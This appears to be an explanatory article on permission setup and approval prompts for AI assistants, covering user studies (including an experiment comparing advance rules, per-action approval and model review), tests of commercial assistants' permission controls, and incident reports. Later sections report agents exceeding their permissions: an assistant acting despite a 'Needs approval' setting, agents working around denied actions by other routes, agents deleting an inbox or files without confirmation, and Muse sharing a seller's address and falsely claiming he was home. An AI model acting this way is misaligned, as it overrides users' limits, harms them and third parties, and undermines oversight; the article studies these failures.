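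People were less comfortable with names and other identifying details when using an AI assistant, though they were no less willing to share overall. Among recipients of messages about someone else, acceptance of the versions with full identification was 13 to 15 percentage points lower when an assistant had sent them. So even a perfect record of the emails someone writes herself might not show what she wants an assistant to write.

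### Approving every message or only the risky ones

In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 450 participants first supplied real details about themselves, including things they wouldn't want colleagues or relatives to know, such as debts or a medical appointment. They then watched an assistant use this information while speaking for them in a simulated group chat, either a weekly work meeting or a discussion of a family trip.

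The experiment varied which information the assistant could use and when it asked for approval before sending messages, which made nine conditions with 50 people in each. The assistant could use all of the participant's information, only the details they were willing to share, or none. It sent messages without asking, asked every time, or asked only when another language model had detected something sensitive.

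An assistant that uses only the details people were willing to share is close to an ideal privacy wizard, because each person had marked her own secrets and the assistant never saw them. Compared with full access, this limit lowered people's concern about privacy by about 1.4 points on a seven-point scale and increased their trust in the assistant. It worked because the participant, unlike the wedding guest, knew exactly which facts might come up.

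Asking people to approve only risky messages, rather than every message, lowered their concern by about 0.8 points and raised their trust by about 0.5. They also felt more in control, although they approved fewer messages. Letting the assistant send everything on its own made no significant difference to concern or trust.

The experiment is less clear about whether people noticed leaks. Among those whose assistant had full access, 68% recognised that it had revealed something sensitive when it asked only about risky messages, compared with 62% when it asked every time and 58% when it never asked. Zhang and colleagues conclude that asking selectively helps people spot leaks. But each group had only 50 people, so the percentages represent 34, 31 and 29 people, and differences this small could easily be due to chance.

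Among the people who approved every message, 38% didn't realise that their assistant had given away something they had marked as private, even though the interface highlighted the sensitive messages it detected. The detector rarely raised a false alarm, but it missed about one leak in six, so an assistant that relied on it would have sent those messages without asking.

### What imaginary requests leave out

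The wording of the MIRA study may have affected the answers. Participants read that MIRA would learn their preferences "so you never have to decide each one individually", which encourages firm answers. The warnings about unnecessary data and the opening questions about privacy encouraged caution. It's hard to say which influence was stronger, so the 33.8% of items that people would always share is a poor estimate of what they would do with their own accounts.

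Comparisons within the study are more trustworthy, because every participant had the same instructions. In real life, people would probably also be more careful with financial data than with their taste in films. But the scenario label "email content" could cover both a newsletter and a doctor's letter in a real inbox, and someone willing to share the first might refuse to share the second.

Decisions in these studies also had no consequences. Participants did not risk missing a flight by refusing to share a passport number, or have to worry about who had the number if they shared it. Groschupp and colleagues did compare participants' answers with the permissions on their phones, but the MIRA study had no such check. Its participants also finished in about 18 minutes, which is too short to show how they would respond to prompts after a month. Zhang and colleagues' experiment was closer to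 real use because the secrets were real, but participants revealed them to simulated colleagues and relatives.

Scenario studies are still useful for testing predictions. If a program can't predict what people choose when every request is labelled, it is unlikely to do better in a messy inbox. A program that does predict these choices still needs a trial with real accounts.

### How many questions a wizard needs

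The results from Wu and colleagues roughly indicate how long a wizard should be. The 181 people in the prediction test averaged 42 firm answers each, and the program could learn from four-fifths of them, or about 33. The "1–4 requests" in the table correspond to a quarter of that, or about eight decisions. So the first eight decisions improved accuracy by 10.8 percentage points, and the next 25 by another 7.4.

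It would therefore be sensible for a setup wizard to ask eight or ten concrete questions. More questions would further reduce the most serious kind of error, since the program wrongly allowed 25% of refused items after eight decisions and 15% after 33. But few people would answer 33 questions before using an assistant, and 15% is still a lot if the items include bank details. Fawaz and colleagues needed more than 100 answers from each person to reach 87% accuracy.

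It also matters which questions a wizard asks. Participants in the MIRA study almost all agreed about sharing their music listening history, so a wizard could safely use a default for that. They were split nearly in half over account credentials and employment details, and disagreed almost as much about passport documents. A wizard would learn much more by asking about those items, and Fang and LeFevre's wizard asked about the friends it was least sure of for the same reason. The program was often wrong about such items, so asking about each one directly would be better than guessing from the others.

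For everything else, the assistant could ask when it isn't sure. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (2025) requires the agent to refer a request to the user if her past decisions don't settle it. At the confidence level that gave 94.4% accuracy in the MIRA study, the assistant would refer about three in four requests, so the user would still have many prompts to answer after a short wizard.

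## An experiment comparing advance rules with approval during use

If a short wizard still leaves users with many prompts, its value depends partly on how they answer them. Yan tested this by having people fill in a four-rule setup form and then supervise a simulated assistant for a day. The experiment is the most direct test so far of a permission wizard for everyday assistants. Yan preregistered it, recording the predictions and planned analysis before collecting the main data. The people who wrote rules stopped less overreach than those who had none, mostly because they approved overreaching actions when the assistant asked.

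### A day with 18 actions

Yan recruited adults in the United States through UserTesting, an online research platform, on 4 and 5 August 2026. Anyone who worked in the software industry was excluded. Participants received $10 for a session of about 11 minutes. After preregistered exclusions, 113 people remained.

Participants began with eight short questions, two for each of the form's four categories. One described an assistant that buys an optional extra the user never asked for. Participants said whether the assistant should do this automatically, ask first or never do it. Their answers didn't affect the assistant, but they gave Yan a record of what people wanted before the day began.

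Participants then supervised the assistant in one of three ways. In the approval group, 34 people allowed or denied every action. In the model-review group, 44 people decided only on actions that a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, had referred to them. In the rules group, 35 people first set each category to allow, ask or never, using a form with nothing selected in advance.

The assistant's job was to sort out the user's inbox and calendar, get her to the airport and finish her travel plans. It attempted 18 actions, of which Yan counted 11 as required for the job and seven as overreach:

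| Category | Required | Overreach |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Book a $35 airport ride | Add $12 travel insurance; buy a $25 lounge pass |
| Sending or publishing | Reply to a dinner host; message a roommate; send a colleague a meeting invitation | Call the airport to confirm the flight; post publicly about the trip |
| Deleting | Move a promotional email to the trash; delete a duplicate itinerary | Permanently delete an old work timesheet |
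| Private information | None | Read recent bank transactions; read private messages |
| No category | Search the inbox for trip confirmations; make two calendar changes; look up the travel time; draft an itinerary | None |

In this scenario, the assistant went beyond its task and added the seven extra actions itself, with no attacker involved. All three groups read the same plain description of each action, and nothing on the screen marked the extra ones as overreach.

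In the rules group, the five actions with no category ran without a prompt. Yan had checked the categories beforehand instead of using a live classifier, so sorting errors couldn't affect the results.

The reviewing model allowed eight actions and referred ten, including all seven cases of overreach. Because it caught every case, the experiment can't show what happens when a reviewing model misses one.

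### Fewer prompts and more overreach

| | Approval group | Model-review group | Rules group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

After adjustment for the actions and their order, the rules group's blocking rate for overreach actions was 20.1 percentage points lower than the approval group's (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points lower than the model-review group's (3.2 to 25.8). The assistant therefore carried out about 1.4 more overreach actions per person in the rules group than in the approval group, and about 1.0 more than in the model-review group.

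A study that makes several comparisons is more likely to find a difference by chance, so Yan also corrected for this. The difference from the approval group remained statistically significant after the strictest correction (*p* = 0.009), but the difference from the model-review group did not (*p* = 0.068).

The comparison groups let 94.1% and 96.9% of the required actions go ahead, so they didn't block overreach simply by refusing everything. Completion was also high in the rules group, where "never" rules stopped only 11 of the 385 required actions.

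The rules also did not bring the assistant's behaviour closer to what people had said they wanted. Yan had predicted that outcomes would match people's opening answers better in the rules group than under model review. The match was 3.3 points worse, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### What the rules cost in time

Yan had also predicted that rules would take less time than approving everything. The rules group answered about 40% fewer prompts than the approval group, but the adjusted time saving was only 12.9 seconds per person. The confidence interval ran from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost, so the experiment doesn't show that the rules saved any time.

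Setup accounts for part of this. The rules group spent 3,414.6 seconds on 381 prompts, or about 98 seconds per person, which leaves about 31 of the 128.8 seconds for writing the four rules. The rules also removed many of the easiest prompts, such as whether to add a confirmed trip to the calendar. People in the rules group spent about nine seconds on each remaining prompt, compared with about eight in the approval group.

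Yan expects the savings to grow over time because people write the rules only once. If the second day were like the first, the rules group would spend 98 seconds on it and the approval group 142. In practice, the approval group would probably get faster, and the rules group would sometimes need to revise their rules.

### Most rules said "ask"

The 35 people in the rules group wrote 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". They therefore made a decision in advance in only 26 rules (18.6%). Sixteen people chose "ask" for all four categories.

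The group faced 245 overreach actions in total, seven for each person:

| Rule that applied | Overreach actions | Carried out | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

The assistant carried out 148 overreach actions. Participants had approved 133 of them at a prompt, and the other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules. Nearly all participants (33 of 35) approved overreach at least once.

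The approval rate was higher in the rules group for every one of the seven actions:

| Overreach action | Approval group | Model-review group | Rules group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete a timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
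| Buy a lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Nearly everyone approved the call to the airport, which suggests that they saw it as part of getting to the flight. Excluding that call, the approval rates are 32%, 40% and 61%, so the gap remains. Yan defines overreach by what the task required, so approving an overreaching action isn't always a mistake. Someone may be glad that the assistant thought of travel insurance, for example, but it's harder to see why it should permanently delete a work timesheet while planning a trip.

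These approval rates aren't fully comparable, because people in the rules group saw a prompt only if their rule was "ask". Someone who chose "never" for private information was never asked about her messages, and she would probably have refused. The prompts therefore went to people more likely to approve. But this selection can't explain the whole gap. Even if participants would have refused all 46 actions that their "allow" and "never" rules decided, they would have approved 133 of 245, or 54%, which is still more than in either of the other groups. The totals for blocked overreach don't have this problem, since they count every action.

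### Approving what should never happen

People in the rules group also approved actions that they had ruled out in the opening questions. For 56 of the overreach actions that led to a prompt, the participant had earlier answered "never" to the matching example. Participants approved 24 of these actions, and 17 of the 35 people approved at least one. They had chosen "ask" as the rule despite their earlier answer, so these approvals didn't break their own rules. A "never" rule would have blocked the action without a prompt.

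Some of these people may have reconsidered when they saw the details. The wording may also have affected their answers, because the matching questions said that the user hadn't asked for the purchase, the deletion or the look through her accounts, while the prompts just described the action. A person who objects to an optional extra she "didn't ask for" may not recognize "Add $12 travel insurance to your trip" as one. If so, a prompt stating that the action went beyond her request might have produced more refusals.

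Private information was the category where a firm rule would have been easiest, because no required action fell into it. Even so, 23 people chose "ask", 10 chose "never" and two chose "allow". The following calculation uses Yan's counts but is not part of the study. The people who chose "ask" approved the bank transactions 15 times and the private messages 17 times. The two "allow" rules let another four actions run. If all 35 people had chosen "never" and answered every other prompt as they did, these 36 actions would not have happened:

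blocked share = (97 + 36) / 245 = 54.3%

This is up from 39.6% and about the same as under model review, but still below the approval group's 59.6%. The five remaining overreach actions account for the shortfall.

In this experiment, a "never" rule would have had no downside for the user, but only because searching the inbox for trip confirmations was not assigned to any category. A real assistant might reasonably classify that search as access to private information, and then the rule would prevent it from finding the trip.

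### Reluctance to settle a whole category

Broad categories may explain why there were so many "ask" rules. A single rule for spending covers both the airport ride and the lounge pass, so "allow" permits too much and "never" blocks something useful. The opening answers provide a rough check. In 66 of the 140 cases, people gave different answers to their two examples from a category, and 53 of those cases became "ask" rules, as expected if broad categories were the cause.

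But this accounts for fewer than half of the 114 "ask" rules. In another 52 cases, people had answered "ask" to both examples, and 51 of those became "ask" rules. A narrower category might not have changed those choices. In the remaining 22 cases, people had given the same firm answer twice. Only 11 became the corresponding rule, and 10 of the others must have become "ask" to reach the total of 114. Two examples per category aren't many, but broad categories probably don't explain all the "ask" rules.

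Yan distinguishes having a preference from committing to it. Someone can dislike an assistant reading her messages and still not want to forbid it in every future case. This reluctance seems reasonable, since participants wrote their rules without knowing what the assistant would try to do. It also fits Cofone's finding that people favoured flexibility.

People who use agents at work also differ over how much to decide in advance. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, mostly about coding agents. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 22.4% said they refused blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time. Yet 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. That advance rule is stricter than what most of Yan's participants chose, although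 a coding agent rarely needs someone's email.

### Why people approved more at the prompt

Users' reluctance to commit to rules in advance explains why so many decisions came back to them, but not why they then approved more overreach than the approval group, which had no rules. If they had wanted to judge each case themselves, their decisions should have resembled that group's.

Writing rules may have made people less careful, because someone who has just set up rules may assume that whatever they let through is probably fine. The timings don't settle this. People in the rules group spent slightly longer on each prompt than people in the approval group, so they don't seem to have rushed. But the approval group's average includes many trivial prompts. The model-review group, whose ten prompts were mostly about overreach, spent 12 seconds on each.

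Approval fatigue probably does not explain the difference in this experiment, because the approval group saw many more prompts and still refused more overreach. Fatigue could matter more over weeks of use.

The prompts may also have meant different things to the three groups. The instructions told the model-review group that the assistant would ask when it was unsure whether an action fitted the request, so each prompt was a mild warning. In the rules group, a prompt only meant that the action belonged to a category the user had set to "ask". Someone who set spending to "ask" may consider whether $12 is a fair price for insurance rather than whether she wanted insurance at all. This could help explain why the rules group differed from the model-review group, but it is a less convincing explanation for the difference from the approval group, whose prompts carried no warning either.

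Yan didn't collect people's reasons, so the experiment can't show which of these explanations is right. The three designs also differed in several ways at once, including when people made decisions and which actions they saw. The experiment therefore compared whole designs and doesn't show that writing rules itself led people to approve more. Yan suggests further experiments that vary the wording and timing of prompts and ask people why they approved each action.

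### Feeling in control

Participants reported high control in all three groups, although the rules group blocked about a third less overreach than the approval group. Ratings of effort, uncertainty, understanding and willingness to use the assistant didn't differ reliably between the rules group and the others either, though the groups were small enough that the experiment could have missed moderate differences. A company that tested only the wizard and asked users whether they felt in control would have received high ratings despite the weaker protection.

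Other studies of people overseeing agents have found the same mismatch. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies with an agent that operates a computer. The researchers' interface spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but it didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy.

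*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports on 36 people who oversaw agents writing code. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, even though their success at finding defects varied a lot. So it isn't enough to record that someone reviewed an action or to ask whether they felt in control, because they may have read and approved a prompt without being protected by it.

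### How far to trust the result

As in the MIRA study, decisions in Yan's experiment had no real consequences, and people might refuse more when the money and messages are their own. This was true for all three groups, though, so the differences between them are more reliable than the exact approval rates. A single 11-minute session also can't show whether people would stop reading the prompts or improve their rules after a bad experience.

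A more specific weakness is that not everyone in the rules group was randomly assigned. Yan assigned the first wave at random, but only 16 people remained in the rules group after exclusions, compared with 34 and 44 in the other groups. Yan then recruited 19 more for the rules group alone. These later participants could have differed from the rest, although everyone took part within the same two days. The result was slightly stronger among the first 94 people, where the rules group blocked 25.0 points less overreach than the approval group and 19.0 points less than the model-review group. The confidence intervals were wide but excluded zero.

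If people in the first wave were equally likely to be assigned to each group, chance would produce a split this uneven only about once in 600 tries. Perhaps the probabilities weren't equal, or more people abandoned the version with the extra setup step. If more people did abandon it, the rules group would contain unusually patient people, and it's hard to say how that would affect their approvals.

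Yan was the sole author and had no access to an institutional ethics board, so the study had no formal ethics review. Participants gave informed consent, and the simulation used no real accounts. Yan used AI coding tools to help write the analysis scripts, checked the reported statistics against the participants' records, and released the code and anonymised records so that others can repeat the analysis. An independent replication with random assignment throughout would test the findings better than any of these checks.

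### Rules that decide more in advance

Yan argues that designers should stop treating "ask" as a safe middle option. A setup form should make clear which decisions a rule settles and which it leaves for later. For example, when someone chooses "ask" for spending, the form could explain that this doesn't block any purchases in advance and that she will have to approve or refuse each one when it comes up.

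The other main proposal is to make rules more specific, using details such as the recipient, the amount, the purpose or the type of data, and to allow exceptions to broad rules. In the simulated day, some of these details would work better than others. A rule allowing messages only to people the user had named would permit the reply to the dinner host and the message to the roommate but block the public post. A rule allowing only deletions the user can undo would protect the timesheet.

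But a spending limit would fail because the required airport ride cost $35, more than the unrequested insurance ($12) or lounge pass ($25). Any limit high enough for the ride would also allow each of the other two. Only a rule about purpose could separate them, and the system would then have to judge what the user's request covered. More specific rules also take longer to write, so Yan proposes testing whether such rules reduce the number of "ask" choices without adding too much setup work or blocking required actions.

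A system could avoid a longer form by learning rules from what the user approves. After a user approved three small purchases, for instance, it could offer to allow later ones automatically. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences. In their survey, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and some interviewees approved requests because they were in a hurry. In some categories of Yan's experiment, a system that learned from approvals would have learned mostly from approvals of access that the task didn't need. All the approvals for private information were of this kind.

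## What deployed assistants ask, and what has gone wrong

The form in Yan's experiment worked as labeled, with "never" blocking an action and "ask" producing a prompt. Commercial assistants offer similar controls, but their labels are less reliable. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent systems in use as of April 2026. Sixteen let people configure the agent's scope, 15 asked for approval at runtime, and 14 accepted policies written in advance. Finding out how these controls behave, however, requires testing them.

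### Five assistants tested in mid-2026

In late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner tested the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots; Claude Cowork and Codex, which work with files on the user's computer; and ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser. Anthropic makes the Claude products and OpenAI makes the others.

The researchers set up each assistant in a clean environment with a new account. They granted a few permissions, such as access to a test Gmail account, and asked the assistant to do simple tasks, such as drafting and sending an email. They repeated the tasks under each available setting, and again after revoking the permission. This method can show that a control fails, but not how often it fails for ordinary users.

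| Assistant | What the user could choose | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | It sometimes approved its own action under "Needs approval" |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approve or refuse each action covered by a permission | There was no way to approve in advance or switch the prompts off |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Nothing | It used Gmail without the approval that chat mode required |
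| Claude Cowork | Whether to grant access to a folder, and whether to allow deletion | The app had no way to take a permission back |
| Codex | Prompts, or review by a language model | Model review covered every tool in the session or none |

Claude's behaviour is the most relevant to a setup form. Although the researchers had selected "Needs approval" for creating drafts, Claude created one without asking, and the browser's log showed the action marked as needing no approval. When asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their request. The researchers reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic.

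A user who chose "Needs approval" would expect to be asked before the assistant created a draft, even though requesting a draft is arguably consent to its creation and a draft does no harm until somebody sends it. The only stricter setting was "Blocked", so she could not require an approval prompt and still use the tool.

ChatGPT's chat mode consistently asked for permission and did not let users approve anything in advance. Its agent mode had no permission settings for the remote browser, so users who switched to it lost the prompts they had relied on in chat mode.

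In Cowork, a new session started without the old permissions, but the old session stayed in the app's history and kept its access if the user reopened it. The researchers found no way to end that access except through the computer's own access controls, where available, or by uninstalling the app.

Michael and Roesner also describe an earlier survey of 18 commercial web agents, which Yi Evie Zhang and Ge Wang presented at the CHI conference on human–computer interaction in April 2026. It found coarse permissions, missing or deceptive options for revoking access, and a gap between the authorisation people selected while using an agent and the broader authorisation that took effect. Claude's "Needs approval" setting is an example of that gap.

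### What has changed since June

Anthropic now explains how to make Claude ask before every use of a particular connector tool, in both chat and Cowork. A connector links Claude to an outside account such as Gmail. This setting appears to address the complaint about drafts, at least for users who find it.

The "Needs approval" setting has become harder to interpret because its effect can depend on a second setting. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes. In Manual, Claude asks before it acts. In Auto, Claude checks its own actions for safety, blocks those it considers unsafe and decides when to ask the user. In Skip, Claude acts without asking or checking.

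In a short how-to in *Claude*, the developer Hartherz warns that "Needs approval" counts as permission when Auto is on. According to AWS's training page *2.2 Modes and Governance*, Auto approves reading under "Always allow" but leaves Claude to decide about writing and deleting. Auto therefore makes "Needs approval" looser and "Always allow" stricter, so a user who filled in the connector settings carefully could misunderstand both.

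The defaults have also moved towards model review. In June, Michael and Roesner found that Claude and Codex asked the user by default. Cowork now preselects Auto when it runs in a Chrome side panel. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, Auto is also becoming the default on Team plans, while new tasks on Enterprise plans still start in Manual outside the side panel.

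This isn't necessarily a step backwards. In Yan's experiment, people with model review blocked more overreach than people who wrote rules, although the reviewing model never missed a case. But Anthropic advises users to stay close, or consider switching to Manual, for work involving money, important files or "messages sent as you", and an assistant that answers someone's email sends such messages all day.

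Users can revoke access by disconnecting a connector in Claude's settings or withdrawing a site's approval in the Chrome extension, which lists approved sites and keeps a history. Neither of Anthropic's two guides explains how to revoke access to a folder shared with Cowork. The findings on ChatGPT describe the product as it was in June, and OpenAI may have changed it since.

Revoking an assistant's access also doesn't undo what it has already done. If the wedding guest disconnects her assistant after it has forwarded her itinerary, the other guests still have the passport number in it.

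### What the first setup asks

To connect Gmail to Claude, a user picks the connector from a directory, reads a description of what it can do, clicks "Connect" and signs in. Any finer choices come afterwards. Hartherz notes that a new connection starts with full permissions, and the user has to open the connector's settings to block the tools that write or delete.

The documented steps include no questions about what the user wants help with, which correspondents or subjects are off limits, who may receive what Claude finds, or when the permission should end. Once the account is connected, Claude can use it whenever it seems relevant, even if the user doesn't name it. If someone connects her mailbox to find a receipt, Claude may later consult it for something else unless she has switched the connector off for that conversation.

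The range of actions an assistant can take can also grow. Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails* reports that Claude's Gmail connector can now send messages. In Google Drive, Claude asks by default before it shares, moves or trashes a file.

Company accounts get something closer to a permission wizard. An administrator can let Claude search and summarise email but not send it, and employees can't override this. People with personal accounts can get much the same result by blocking tools, but nobody suggests it to them during setup.

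In Chrome, the main choice is a menu with the three modes. Whatever the user's settings, Anthropic says Claude must not make purchases, permanently delete emails or follow instructions it finds in emails and web pages. These are good rules for an assistant with access to an inbox. But Anthropic also says that nothing automatically checks Claude's actions in Skip mode, so in that mode the rules presumably depend on Claude following them.

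Claude in Slack requests access at a more useful moment, when the user already knows which task the access is for. According to Anthropic's documentation, a private prompt appears the first time a task needs one of the user's own connectors. It offers three choices, including "Allow", which starts the work in Auto, and "Allow with review".

Meta's assistant, Muse, leaves more of the decision to software. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* summarises the company's description of the system. Each person's agent runs on its own machine in the cloud, alongside a separate program called Sentinel. Sentinel must approve anything Muse sends to the internet, and it prompts the user when it determines that this is necessary. Muse also needs approval before sensitive actions. This is a stronger design than relying on the agent to check its own actions, but the user still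 depends on Sentinel to predict what she would want to be asked about.

### How people answer the prompts

When an assistant asks for permission, the protection depends on how carefully people read the request. The best recent evidence is Salerno and colleagues' survey of 107 software practitioners. When asked how they handled permission requests (they could choose more than one answer), 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default.

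About three-quarters of participants (76.6%) paid closer attention to requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. One interviewee said he didn't read everything because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Reading selectively is reasonable as long as dangerous requests look different from routine ones.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the company's coding agent reject only 3% of individual permission requests, but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval before starting work. By June 2026, 62% of users had either switched permission checks off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for the tool that runs commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

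The contrast between the 3% and 39% figures suggests that people engage more with a description of a whole task than with a series of small steps. But the 3% may be low because most requests deserve approval, not because people approve blindly, and the 39% includes people who rejected a plan to ask for changes, as they often do. Anthropic was also using these figures to justify asking users less often.

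This makes one change in Claude's Chrome extension look unfortunate. The older side panel showed a plan listing the websites Claude intended to visit and its approach, and Claude needed new permission to depart from it. The Cowork panel replacing it doesn't present a plan to approve. In Manual mode, it asks about each action instead, and programmers hardly ever refuse requests of that kind.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that approval fatigue is more than impatience. To judge a step properly, a person has to remember the goal, follow what the agent has already done and imagine what might go wrong, all while trying to get her own work done. If the agent is usually right, she gets little practice at catching mistakes and gradually loses track of the task. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an "irony of automation",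 in which operators become less prepared for failures as the automatic system improves.

Much of the evidence for this argument comes from other kinds of automation, and Mitchell and colleagues did not run an experiment of their own. But if they are right, a more capable assistant could make its user's approvals less valuable, even if the prompts stayed the same.

### What went wrong in 290 reports of file damage

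Approval can fail because people stop looking or because the prompt doesn't show them what they need to see. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) found both problems among 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, and 205 of them came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. In 158 cases, someone had suffered confirmed harm. The rest demonstrated attacks or described weaknesses.

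The researchers sorted the causes by who or what had failed, and one report could have several causes. The language model was a cause in 168 reports, the program that runs the model's commands in 218, and user review in 105. In 80 of those 105, actions had gone ahead under automatic approval, often because people had turned on "YOLO mode", which removes the prompts. The prompt was uninformative in 31 of the 105, so at least six reports involved both problems.

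An assistant's request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in that file. Even an attentive user can't give informed permission if the prompt shows the command but not what it will do.

Strict settings sometimes led to harm as well. One person had delete protection on, which stopped the agent from deleting duplicate files. He turned it off so that the agent could finish, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. A wizard that recommended the safest option would have turned on the same protection, and he would still have had a reason to turn it off.

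The figure of 105 may overstate how many incidents better review would have prevented, since some users might have approved the action anyway and some of the reports describe weaknesses that hadn't yet harmed anyone. The collection also contains only failures, because a user who reads a prompt, refuses it and keeps her files has nothing to report.

### From code to personal accounts

The practitioner study and the file-damage reports mostly concern coding agents. Users of email and calendar agents probably feel the same pressure to approve quickly, since a long series of prompts is tedious in any kind of work. People without technical training may also find it harder to judge what an agent is doing.

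Prompts about email can show the effect of an action directly. A user learns far more from seeing the recipient and the full text of a message than from seeing a line of code, though she can still overlook a sentence.

Read-only access to a mailbox can still expose private information, such as a brother's operation. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% of the programmers were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions. This makes sense for programming, because reading a file doesn't damage it, but many of the same programmers said they would never let an agent see their email.

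Mistakes in personal accounts are also harder to reverse than mistakes in code. Programmers usually keep earlier versions of their code. In the file-damage reports where the outcome was known, 31% of victims could recover easily and 40% permanently lost at least some data. An email account may keep deleted messages for a while, but a disclosure can't be undone.

Agents can also use another method to do something the user has refused. One programmer told Salerno and colleagues that after he denied several requests from Codex, it stopped asking and carried on by other means. He couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limits he had set. In clearer cases from the file-damage reports, agents that weren't allowed to use the built-in delete function ran a delete command instead.

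Something similar could happen across personal accounts. If the wedding guest forbids her assistant to read her doctor's emails, it might obey but still learn from her calendar about an appointment she wanted to keep from it. A setup form would need a question about whether "never" applies to one action or to the information itself, because few users would think of the difference unprompted.

### An inbox deleted despite an instruction to ask

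In February 2026, TechCrunch reported that an OpenClaw agent had deleted email belonging to Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta, without her confirmation. She had told it to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and to confirm with her before acting. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

She said the same routine had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the agent had to shorten its record of the conversation to make room. In doing so, it lost the instruction to wait for her approval.

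Yue had already told the agent what she wanted, and she had chosen the cautious option, so a setup question would have revealed nothing new. Her instruction failed because it existed only as text that the agent could lose. In the file-damage reports, Zhong and colleagues counted 28 cases in which an agent lost instructions from its working memory this way, and 38 in which the agent still had the instruction but ignored it.

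A form could have helped if a separate program had enforced the answer. An "ask" rule enforced this way would have held back the first deletion until she replied. Read-only access would also have prevented the loss, but then the agent couldn't have tidied anything even with her approval. She also needed a way to stop the agent remotely, which a screen could explain during setup.

In a similar loss in January, the request was vague rather than forgotten. Age of Product's *Working with Cowork* describes a user who asked Claude Cowork to "clean up" a folder on the day the product launched, and Cowork permanently deleted 11 GB of files. A setup question about deletion might have prevented this, since many people would choose to be asked first. Anthropic instead added a confirmation prompt for deletion, which protects users who never open the settings.

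### A home address given to a buyer

In September 2026, the Guardian reported that Muse had sent a stranger to a user's home. According to Bot Mutiny's retelling of the report, *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), Matt Robb had listed a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. A buyer called Usman asked about it, agreed on a price and received an address in Toronto. When he arrived with his wife and daughter, he wrote that he was outside and got the reply "yep I'm here!"

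Robb wasn't there and didn't know anyone was coming. Muse had written all the messages. Usman left after 20 minutes, and an hour later Muse sent him an apology for having been "tied up". Usman thought he had been talking to Robb throughout.

Robb, a consumer technology reviewer, said he had entered his address as the pickup location but had never allowed Muse to give it to buyers. He also said Muse had accepted low offers without consulting him and had never told him about the sale.

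Meta's position is less clear. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, wrote that the company was then investigating, and that Muse might have been acting on authorisation it already had. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *Meta AI智能体Muse被指未经许可泄露用户住址，擅自约买家上门交易* (2026), quotes a reply from David Singleton of Meta, who said the company had looked into similar complaints and repeatedly found that Muse was following users' direct instructions.

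Both accounts may be right. A pickup address is useful only if the buyer eventually gets it, so a program could easily treat the completed field as permission to share it. Robb could just as reasonably have expected to approve the buyer first. Muse later wrote "I never asked for consent", but this isn't conclusive, because a language model's explanation of its own behaviour may not describe the real cause.

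A setup question probably would have helped here. Every pickup sale involves telling someone where to go, so Meta's designers could have foreseen the decision. They could have asked "When may Muse give a buyer your address?" and preselected "after I approve the sale". In 2010, Fang and LeFevre's wizard already asked Facebook users who could see their home address.

But that question would not have covered everything that went wrong. Few designers would think to ask, "May Muse say that you are at home when you aren't?" If Robb had approved the sale and then gone out, Usman could still have received the same false reply. A message to Robb when the buyer set a time would have been more useful than another question. Usman was the one who wasted an evening, but he had no settings.

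Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Assistant Uncovers a User's Family Location* (2026) reports that Muse had also surprised an early tester by using an Amazon shipping address to work out where the tester's family lived. The report doesn't describe Muse telling anyone else. Still, someone who agrees to connect a shopping account is probably thinking about her orders, not about where her parents live. A setup screen could warn her by showing a few examples of what the assistant can learn from each account.

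### How often this happens

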